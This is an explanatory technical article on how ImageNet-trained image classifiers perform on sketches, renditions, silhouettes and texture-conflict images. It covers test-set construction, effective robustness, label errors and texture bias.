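# Image classifiers on sketches, renditions and silhouettes: what happens when texture, color and context are removed

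## What does it mean to remove a cue, and how is the damage measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most classifiers are neural networks trained on labeled photographs, and the good ones are usually right about new photographs. The same networks make far more mistakes on drawings, paintings, silhouettes and other pictures that lack part of what a photograph contains, and they do much worse than people on these pictures.

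A photograph of a cat on a sofa shows the fur's texture and color, the cat's outline, the contours inside that outline (eyes, mouth, the edge of a foreleg against the chest) and the sofa. A line drawing keeps the outline and inner contours but drops nearly everything else. A silhouette, filled in with black, keeps only the outline.

| Picture | Texture | Color | Inner contours | Outline | Background |
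|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color photograph | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Greyscale photograph | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, without color |
| Line drawing | almost none | no | yes | yes | usually blank |
| Black silhouette | no | no | no | yes | blank |

*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 160 color photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. All had a white background, so there was no surrounding context to remove. The experimenters made a greyscale version, a silhouette and a software-traced edge drawing from each photograph, then had people and four networks name the object in every picture. Both people and networks got almost all the color and greyscale pictures right, though for the networks this was partly because the experimenters had kept only photographs that all four recognized. The networks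 were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

That last result seems odd at first, because an edge drawing has the silhouette's outline as well as the inner contours. If lost information alone explained the gap, the gap should have narrowed. Geirhos and colleagues point to a confound in that the networks had seen no sketches in training, and networks tend to cope badly with any large change in image statistics. Removing a cue from a photograph therefore also turns it into a kind of image the network wasn't trained on. Separating the effect of the missing cue from the effect of the unfamiliar kind of image is a large part of the difficulty in this field.

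Geirhos and colleagues use "feature" for what a network has learned and "cue" for a property of the object, such as its color. The background is also a cue, though it belongs to the scene. A *texture* is an image region whose local statistics are the same throughout, so any patch of fur is statistically similar to any other patch of the same fur. This depends on scale, since a picture packed with bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. A *silhouette* is the object's bounding contour in two dimensions. *Shape* is broader and covers all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. Reducing an object to a silhouette therefore removes much of its shape as well as its texture, so we can't attribute a low score on silhouettes to missing texture alone.

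### Photographs only, more or less

Most of the networks in this research learned from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The standard version comes from a yearly recognition contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers searched for each class name in several languages on image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each result contained the object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instructions, which asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A network trained only on ImageNet has therefore learned from very few drawings, which makes them a useful test.

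ImageNet does contain a few renditions. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the whole validation set and marked toys, drawings and other artificial or stylized depictions as renditions. Of the 31,448 images with a single valid label, 410 (1.3%) were renditions. All ten models they tested scored lower on these than on single-label images in general, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Russakovsky and colleagues had seen the problem much earlier, when they examined the mistakes that GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, made on 1,500 test images. They attributed about 6% of those mistakes to paintings, sketches, plush toys, statues and the like. A trained human annotator who labeled the same images made no mistakes of that type.

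Any such count depends on how one separates natural images from renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) generally counts a picture as natural if it preserves fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified. A photorealistic painting would be natural under that rule but a rendition under the rule of Volkov and colleagues. The 2024 paper also found that almost all the ImageNet test sets it examined contain both natural images and renditions.

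In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out images of the kind the network learned from, usually ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on the same classes in a different kind of image. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% on ImageNet photographs of 200 classes and 36.1% on renditions of those classes, a drop of 56 points. The two figures are comparable because they cover the same classes. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them lookalike dog breeds, ResNet-50 gets only about 76% of the photographs right. Comparing that figure with 36.1% would give a drop of about 40 points and understate the damage by more than a quarter.

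### Absent, randomized, or pointing the wrong way

Researchers do three different things to a cue, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

The cue can be *absent*. A silhouette has no fur at all, and the network has to work with what is left.

The cue can be *randomized*. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted cat still has plenty of texture, but that texture comes from the painting and carries almost no information about cats.

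Or the cue can *point to the wrong class*. The same group used a slower method of style transfer to give objects the texture of another category. In the best-known example, ResNet-50 labels a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant".

A toy classifier shows the difference between removing a cue and replacing it with a misleading one. Suppose it gives one point to the class that best matches the shape and two points to the class that best matches the texture, then picks the class with the most points. On the photograph, "cat" gets three points. On the silhouette, "cat" gets one point and every other class gets zero, so the answer is still right. On the repainted cat, the answer is wrong if the brushwork resembles the texture of another class, and right if it resembles no class in particular. On the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" always beats "cat" by two points to one. The classifier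 recognizes the cat's shape equally well in all four cases. Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly, but a network that answers "elephant" may also be able to recognize the shape of a cat, and only silhouettes or drawings can settle whether it can.

Accuracy is the natural score when a cue is absent or randomized, because the image still has one right answer. Cue-conflict images have no right answer, and the human participants were told so. For these images, the measure is how often the answer matches the shape and how often it matches the texture.

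Renditions made by people mix all three operations. A pencil outline of an elephant has hardly any texture, an oil painting has brushwork, and a plush elephant has the surface of a teddy bear, which is an ImageNet class.

### Many models, one line

A 56-point drop for one network could mean that the network is poor or that the pictures are hard, so researchers usually test many networks at once. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers train a varied set of models on images from one source, then measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from that source and on the shifted set. They plot each model as one point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical.

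The points could have formed a cloud. Quite often they lie close to a straight line, the trend line. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original recipe as closely as they could, and their line was

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

The slope of 1.11 means that each additional point of accuracy on the old photographs goes with 1.11 additional points on the new ones. The intercept, −20.2%, is where the line crosses the vertical axis. Because the slope is above 1, better models lose fewer points on the new photographs: AlexNet, from 2012, fell 12.5 points (from 56.5% to 44.0%), and the best network tested fell 10.7 (from 82.9% to 72.2%). If the line were shallow, meaning its slope was below 1, better models would lose more.

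Taken literally, the formula gives a model with 10% original accuracy a new accuracy of −9%. Accuracy stops at 0% and 100%, so a straight line in percentages can hold only over part of the range. Miller and colleagues therefore stretch both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}).$$

z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the given share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1.0 and 97.7% becomes 2.0. A rise from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84.1%, which is reasonable if the last mistakes are the hardest to eliminate. Points that form a curve when plotted as percentages tend to form a straight line on the probit scale. For the photographs of Recht and colleagues, a straight line on this scale accounts for 99.6% of the variance among 219 models.

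The choice of scale also changes what "slope" means, and this is easy to overlook. Take a line with slope 1 and intercept −1 on the probit scale, so that the shift costs every model exactly one unit:

| In-distribution accuracy | Probit value | Minus 1 | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | −1 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 50.0% | 0 | −1 | 15.9% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |

When the same line is plotted in percentages, its slope changes along its length. From the first row to the second, a model gains 34.1 points on photographs and 13.6 on the shifted set, a slope of 0.4. The slope is 1.0 between the second and third rows and 2.5 between the third and fourth. Because the slope depends on which models are included, calling a trend line shallow means little without giving the axes and the range.

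Some shifts don't produce a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested models on microscope images of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these images. With that much scatter, there is no trend to compare a new model with.

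### Above the line

Where there is a line, it gives a fair standard for comparing models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two imaginary models to explain why such a standard is needed. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second model started ten points ahead and finished only one point ahead, losing 14 points to the first model's 5, so its higher shifted accuracy is not evidence that it handles the shift better.

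Their remedy is *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend line, which converts a standard accuracy into the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model. If the line of Recht and colleagues applied to the two imaginary models, the first would have an expected shifted accuracy of 68.6% and an effective robustness of +6.4 points. The second would have an expected shifted accuracy of 79.7% and an effective robustness of −3.7 points.

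Taori and colleagues fit β only to the 78 of their 204 models that they call standard, meaning models trained only on ImageNet's training set, with no special measures for robustness. They scale the axes with the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which is closely related to the probit. Fitting β to a different set of ordinary models would shift the line and change every effective robustness value.

A model can also sit above the line and still be useless, if the intervention that put it there lowered its accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, a model's accuracy on the shifted test with an intervention minus its accuracy on that test without it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, shrank the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5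 points, mostly by making the network worse at photographs. Accuracy on renditions also fell, from 36.1% to 31.4%, a relative robustness of −4.7 points.

CLIP has drawn more attention than any other model for its place above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented it as an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with the written names of the classes and picks the closest. This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it uses none of ImageNet's labeled photographs.

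This makes CLIP slightly harder to compare with the other networks in the plot, because ImageNet's validation photographs are not held-out data of the kind it learned from, and errors in their labels may lower its score more than those of supervised networks. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the labels to be wrong. With their corrected labels, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points for three versions of SigLIP, a later model of the same family as CLIP, and by at most 1.2 points for the networks they class as supervised. If CLIP is like SigLIP in this, the old labels understate its ImageNet accuracy, so the line predicts too low a shifted accuracy for it and its effective robustness comes out perhaps one to three points too high (errors in the labels of the shifted test sets could offset some of that). This correction is small compared with the effect. Over seven shifted test sets, Radford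 and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy.

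## How were the test sets built, and which cues does each one remove?

The renditions on which ResNet-50 scored 36.1% belong to ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues built this set mainly by searching Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for a class name together with a kind of rendition, as in "lighthouse cartoon". They used many kinds, including paintings, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures, plush objects and video games. Paid online workers then selected the results that showed the named class, and graduate students removed pictures with a wrong label or more than one label. That left 30,000 images in 200 classes.

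The test set of renditions covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for several reasons. Some objects, such as radiators, are depicted in far fewer media than others, such as strawberries. A few classes, such as triceratops, already consist largely of renditions in ImageNet, so they would test little that is new. With all 1,000 classes, the workers would also have had to tell a cartoon of a Norwich terrier from a cartoon of a Norfolk terrier. Leaving out such lookalikes keeps the labels cleaner and means that a network's remaining mistakes are gross ones. However, choosing classes that people like to depict probably favors objects with a distinctive shape.

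In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes but contains only sketches. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, with the color filter set to black and white. From the first 100 results per class, they deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class, and when fewer remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number. This would match the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, but the released version has 50,889. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly.

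ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not independent tests, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Before adding the drawings, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and a "pirate ship" class that Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

### What style transfer does to a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting ImageNet's photographs with a style transfer method called adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN). Huang and Belongie had introduced AdaIN a year earlier in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017).

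The method relies on the maps, called channels, that each layer of a convolutional network produces. Each channel records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. For example, one channel might respond to a certain kind of brushstroke, and its average value would be high for a painting full of such strokes.

AdaIN works in three steps. The first layers of a pretrained network, VGG-19, turn both the photograph x and the painting y into stacks of channels. Then, channel by channel, the method gives the photograph's values the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's values:

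$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

Finally a decoder, a second network trained for the purpose, turns the altered channels back into a picture.

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four places in the photograph, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. If the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the painting, the four values become 6, 6, 14 and 14. The channel now has the painting's mean and standard deviation, but its high and low values are in the same places as before. This is roughly why the brushwork changes but the lemur stays in place.

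Huang and Belongie also included a parameter, α, that controls the blend of the photograph's original channels with the altered ones. At α = 0 the decoder approximately reconstructs the photograph, and at α = 1 it uses only the altered channels. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1 and stylized each photograph only once. They had 79,434 paintings for about 1.33 million photographs in the training and validation sets, so each painting was used about 17 times on average.

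They chose AdaIN over the iterative method used for the cue-conflict images for two reasons. They wanted to ensure that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on cue-conflict images merely because it was used to the same stylization technique. AdaIN is also much faster. By Huang and Belongie's timings, the iterative method takes about 14 seconds for a small image, while AdaIN takes 0.027 seconds. At those speeds, stylizing all of ImageNet on a single graphics card of the time would take about seven months with the iterative method and ten hours with AdaIN.

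The texture in Stylized-ImageNet can fairly be called randomized, though traces of the original remain. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can use small patches of an image but not how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of images when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, and 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. So most of the useful local information is gone, and what remains is mostly in the larger arrangement. Still, 10.0% is twenty times the 0.5% expected from five random guesses among 1,000 classes. Some local information survives because AdaIN applies the same shift and stretch everywhere in a channel, so if fur and sofa differed in that channel before, they still differ afterwards.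 Even a tiny patch can also include a bit of contour.

The photograph's colors are usually lost as well, because the result takes on the painting's palette. Huang and Belongie describe an optional step that preserves the photograph's colors by first recoloring the painting to match them.

### The 160 objects on white

Geirhos and colleagues made far fewer greyscale, silhouette and edge images, with much more manual work. Most of the 160 original photographs came from image searches such as "car white background". When a search returned too few images, the experimenters used photographs from ImageNet's validation set and whitened the backgrounds if necessary.

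The greyscale version is a plain conversion. For the silhouettes, software traced each object and filled it with black, and then someone checked every picture and corrected it by hand. Software alone can't do this properly, because it requires knowing that a car's wheel should be black and the hole in a doughnut should not. For the edge drawings, the experimenters blurred the greyscale picture slightly and then ran the Canny edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. The blur suppresses lines from fine texture such as fur, but bold markings can still leave edges.

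For the cue-conflict images, they combined these photographs with 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and the textures for objects like bottles were pictures of many bottles side by side. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category (a bicycle with bicycle texture), because their cues don't conflict. A substantial fraction of the rest were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

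In a set of 160 pictures, each picture counts for 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 30,000 pictures, the margin is about half a point. The small sets can therefore show a big gap between people and networks, but they can't rank two similar networks.

Keeping only photographs that all four networks recognized also slightly exaggerates how much more accuracy the networks lose than people do. The selection guarantees that the networks start at 100%, but some of their correct answers were presumably lucky, so their accuracy could drop a few points even if a change made the pictures no harder. The selection did not inflate the human participants' starting accuracy in this way.

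### PACS and DomainNet

Two other collections come from research on domain generalization, where researchers usually train a model on several kinds of picture and test it on a kind left out of training. PACS has seven classes in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. As Wang and colleagues point out, the sketches are the only domain without color. A network that learned to use color in the other three domains cannot use it on the sketches.

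DomainNet is far larger, with 586,575 images in 345 classes, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021). The images cover six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, real photographs, sketches and "quickdraw". For most domains, its makers entered a class name and a domain name into several search engines, and 20 annotators then spent 2,500 hours removing mislabeled images. The 172,500 quickdraw images came from players of the game "Quick Draw!".

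Comparing results on these sets with results on ImageNet-R requires some care. A network trained on paintings and cartoons has already seen renditions before it is tested on the PACS sketches. DomainNet has classes that ImageNet lacks, such as the Great Wall of China, so an ImageNet classifier can be tested on only part of it.

### Several cues at once

| Test set | Texture | Color | Shape | Background |
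|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | removed or replaced, depending on the medium | varies | kept, often simplified or distorted | varies |
| ImageNet-Sketch | mostly removed | removed | kept, as drawn | usually removed |
| Stylized-ImageNet | randomized | randomized | mostly kept | layout kept, texture and color randomized |
| Greyscale objects | kept | removed | kept | blank from the start |
| Silhouettes | removed | removed | outline only | blank from the start |
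| Edge drawings | mostly removed | removed | kept | blank from the start |
| Cue-conflict images | in conflict | in conflict | kept, sometimes hard to see | covered with the conflicting texture |
| PACS sketches | mostly removed | removed | kept, as drawn | usually removed |
| DomainNet | varies by domain | varies by domain | kept, very crudely in quickdraw | varies by domain |

Only the greyscale pictures change just one cue. Pictures in ImageNet-Sketch lack color, most texture and usually a background. If a network classifies 70% of ImageNet's photographs correctly and 25% of the sketches, we can't tell from those scores how much of the 45-point drop comes from losing each cue. The sketches alone therefore can't show that a network relies on texture, although people often interpret low scores that way and may well be right.

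Even the cues marked "kept" may be altered in a drawing. People who draw a cat pick a typical pose, leave out some features and exaggerate others, so the drawn shape may not match that of any photographed cat. Sketches also retain some texture, since pen strokes can suggest hair. Wang and colleagues found an Afghan hound in ImageNet-Sketch that AlexNet labeled as a mop with 74% confidence, which they attributed to the resemblance between the dog's coat and the head of a mop.

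The table doesn't show which test images have a matching photograph. Every image in Stylized-ImageNet, and every silhouette, has one that shows the same object in the same pose at the same size, so one can compare the two versions and attribute any change in the network's answer to the manipulation. The drawings in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have no matching photographs. Besides lacking some cues, they differ in pose and framing, and they reflect the habits of the people who made them and the way search engines selected them. However, people made these pictures, whereas a program generated the stylized images.

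### Photographs among the drawings

People searching the web for drawings also find photographs, and not all of them get filtered out. The team behind *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* labeled 1,000 images by hand from each of a dozen test sets. They applied their texture rule for telling natural images from renditions and put mixed and borderline cases in an ambiguous pile. These are their counts for ImageNet's validation set, the two ImageNet rendition sets and DomainNet:

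| Set (1,000 images each) | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet real | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| DomainNet painting | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet clipart | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet infographic | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet sketch | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

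The domain labels are least reliable in DomainNet. A tenth of its "paintings" are natural images, and a ninth of its "real" photographs are renditions. A network trained on those "real" photographs has therefore trained on thousands of renditions.

Any assessment of ImageNet-R depends heavily on how its ambiguous images are counted. These include tattoos with a lot of visible skin and sculptures surrounded by real objects. Hendrycks and colleagues meant to include such images, so by their standards they are not errors.

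The same team also trained classifiers to sort images by domain and ran them over the complete sets. At their ordinary settings, the classifiers labeled 9.75% of ImageNet-R natural, compared with 2.2% in the hand count. The hand count is more trustworthy, because even on a web sample with plenty of photographs, only 79% of the images the classifier labeled natural were natural, and false alarms will make up a larger share in a set with hardly any photographs. Still, the hand count could be somewhat low. The annotator started from labels made by a rough model trained to tell the photograph sets from the rendition sets, and any mistake the annotator missed would tend to match the set's official description. At a much stricter setting, the classifiers still labeled 3.6% of ImageNet-R natural. The true share is probably much closer to 2% than to 10%.

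What does this do to a score? If a share p of the test images are really photographs, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{accuracy on renditions} + p\times\text{accuracy on photographs}.$$

Take ResNet-50, with 92.1% on photographs of the 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. With p = 2.2%, its accuracy on true renditions would be 34.8%, so the stray photographs are worth little more than a point. With p = 9.75% it would be about 30%. (Both figures lump the ambiguous images in with the renditions.)

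The same small contamination matters more when the score is low. AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs. If it did equally well on the 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch that consists of natural images, they would account for 2.8 of the 12.0 percentage points it scores on the full set, or nearly a quarter of its correct answers. That is likely an overestimate, because these natural images are mostly black-and-white and probably harder than ordinary photographs.

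Stray photographs also raise some models' scores more than others'. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports scores on the original test sets and on versions cleaned with the domain classifiers. Averaged over seven rendition sets, a CLIP model trained only on natural images dropped from 22.0% to 17.8% after the cleaning. Another CLIP model, trained on an equally large random sample of web images that included drawings, dropped only from 40.7% to 39.6%. The gap between the two models is therefore about three points smaller on the original sets than on the cleaned ones. However, the cleaning also shrank ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847, mostly by dropping unclear cases, so the cleaned scores are not exact corrections for the stray photographs.

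### Duplicates and wrong labels

The flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch do less harm. A network usually gives a drawing and its mirror image the same answer, so a copied drawing counts twice. The set therefore provides less evidence than 50,000 distinct drawings would, especially for classes with few usable sketches, but the copies don't bias scores up or down.

Stylized-ImageNet inherits duplicate images from ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a study that found groups of duplicate photographs in which each copy had a different label, apparently because whoever removed the duplicates had looked for them only within a class. Stylization gives the copies the styles of different paintings but leaves their conflicting labels unchanged, so a model that gives two copies the same answer can get at most one right.

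Stylized-ImageNet also inherits ImageNet's ordinary label errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts 11.1% of the validation set's labels as wrong, using the relabeling by Volkov and colleagues and excluding images the annotators were unsure about. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch avoid these individual errors because their pictures were newly collected, but they still take their classes from ImageNet, and some of those classes overlap.

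The closest thing to a measurement of how many sketches are mislabeled comes from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images, some of them sketches, that CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops of each one. Guo had an annotator label a sample of these images without seeing any model's answer. Among the sketches the annotator could decide, 34% had a wrong label.

The share of wrong labels across all of ImageNet-Sketch is presumably well below a third, though no independent relabeling exists to measure it. Keeping only the images that models fail on selects for mislabeled ones, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabeled image counts as failing. On ImageNet's validation photographs, Guo found that 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

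Wrong labels lower a good model's score by more points than a bad model's. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong one, so the highest possible score is 90%. A model that recognizes 40% of the pictures then scores 36%, a loss of four points, and one that recognizes 90% scores 81%, a loss of nine.

However, real models sometimes match a wrong label. Guo rescored the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the classes present in each picture counted as correct in addition to the original label. On the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, its score rose from 64.3% to only 65.3% when *only* the classes present counted. The model had lost credit for many correct answers because of wrong labels, but it had also gained credit for naming things that weren't there.

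Correcting the labels can also change effective robustness. For 22 models of CLIP's type, corrections across all of ImageNet-Hard moved it from 3.7 points below the trend line to 2.1 points above. Two AI models supplied some of those corrections. On the half that people had relabeled, effective robustness rose from 12.5 points below the line to 8.4 points below. ImageNet-Hard is an extreme case because CLIP's failures determined which images it includes, so the corrections for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch should be smaller.

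## Do networks trained on photographs rely on texture, color and background?

Silhouettes and edge drawings can't show whether a network depends on the texture they lack or just does badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict images to get around this problem. An image of a cat with elephant skin has color and fine detail all over, so its statistics are closer to a photograph's than a sketch's are. Its shape and texture also point to different classes, so the network's answer shows which one it relied on more.

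### Shape against texture

Ten of the study's 97 observers classified the 1,280 cue-conflict images, and each observer took part in only one of the nine experiments. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. Observers had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Four networks classified the same images, and the experimenters mapped each network's 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

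The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues. If $n_s$ answers name the shape class and $n_t$ name the texture class, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture also appeared in much deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

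Two more groups of ten people saw the same images. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the original group, while those told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Perhaps people can't help seeing shape, but the textures in these images may also be hard for people to identify. Results in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) support the second explanation. In that study, 88 people named either the shape or the texture in such images. Their answers were scored for agreement with one another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people recognized almost all the original texture pictures, so style transfer seems to make textures harder to recognize for people more than for networks. The 95.9%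 may therefore be partly due to people being unable to make out the textures.

The ratio also leaves out images that a network assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reported that a ResNet-50 they trained assigned 11.7% of the images to the shape class and 48.4% to the texture class, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It assigned the remaining 40% to other classes. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at recognizing both.

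### How much a small patch can do

A preference for texture would make sense if texture were enough to classify most photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested roughly this idea with BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 pixel filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that each feature in the last layer depends only on a square patch of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives every patch a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network averages these scores over the whole image. Because an average ignores order, a BagNet can't use the arrangement of the patches. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 9-pixel patch covers 0.16% of the area.

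The steep drop on Stylized-ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues found for 9-pixel patches shrinks as the patches grow. The scores show how often the right class was among the five best guesses, for networks trained and tested on the same set:

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 60.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 51.0 |
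| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 |
| ResNet-50, unrestricted | 92.9% | 79.0% | 13.9 |

A network can thus do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts. The 17-pixel BagNet is about as accurate as AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. This approach mostly fails on stylized images.

This doesn't prove that ordinary networks work like BagNets, since they can also use the arrangement of image patches. In one of several tests for similarities, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture synthesis algorithm that keeps local patterns but destroys the global layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. However, the algorithm works by matching statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may have made the pictures unusually easy for a network like VGG-16. The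 method doesn't work well with ResNets, so the same test isn't available for them.

Another test covers several patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the combined effect should equal the sum of the individual effects. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant patches, so "bag of patches" describes them less well.

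Local evidence can also be a small shape rather than texture. Many of the patches that Brendel and Bethge found most influential lay along the edges of objects or on parts such as eyes and legs. The BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks. They often recognized the tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers like to be photographed holding one.

### Where the preference comes from

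The preference for texture isn't built into the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Hermann and colleagues used pictures of a large letter made up of many copies of a small one. They trained some AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. Both architectures learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

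Hermann and colleagues then varied how networks learn from ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that the way the photographs are altered during training mattered most. The standard recipe uses random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. Such a crop may contain plenty of a cat's fur but only part of its outline, so texture becomes the more dependable cue. Training on a fixed central crop instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and that of the three other architectures by 5 to 9 points, but all four lost accuracy on ImageNet.

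Distorting colors, blurring and adding noise also helped, and the effects added up. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + color distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
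| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent distortion | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times the training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher ratio isn't just a result of the network getting worse at textures. (Whether a higher shape bias makes a network more robust is a separate question.)

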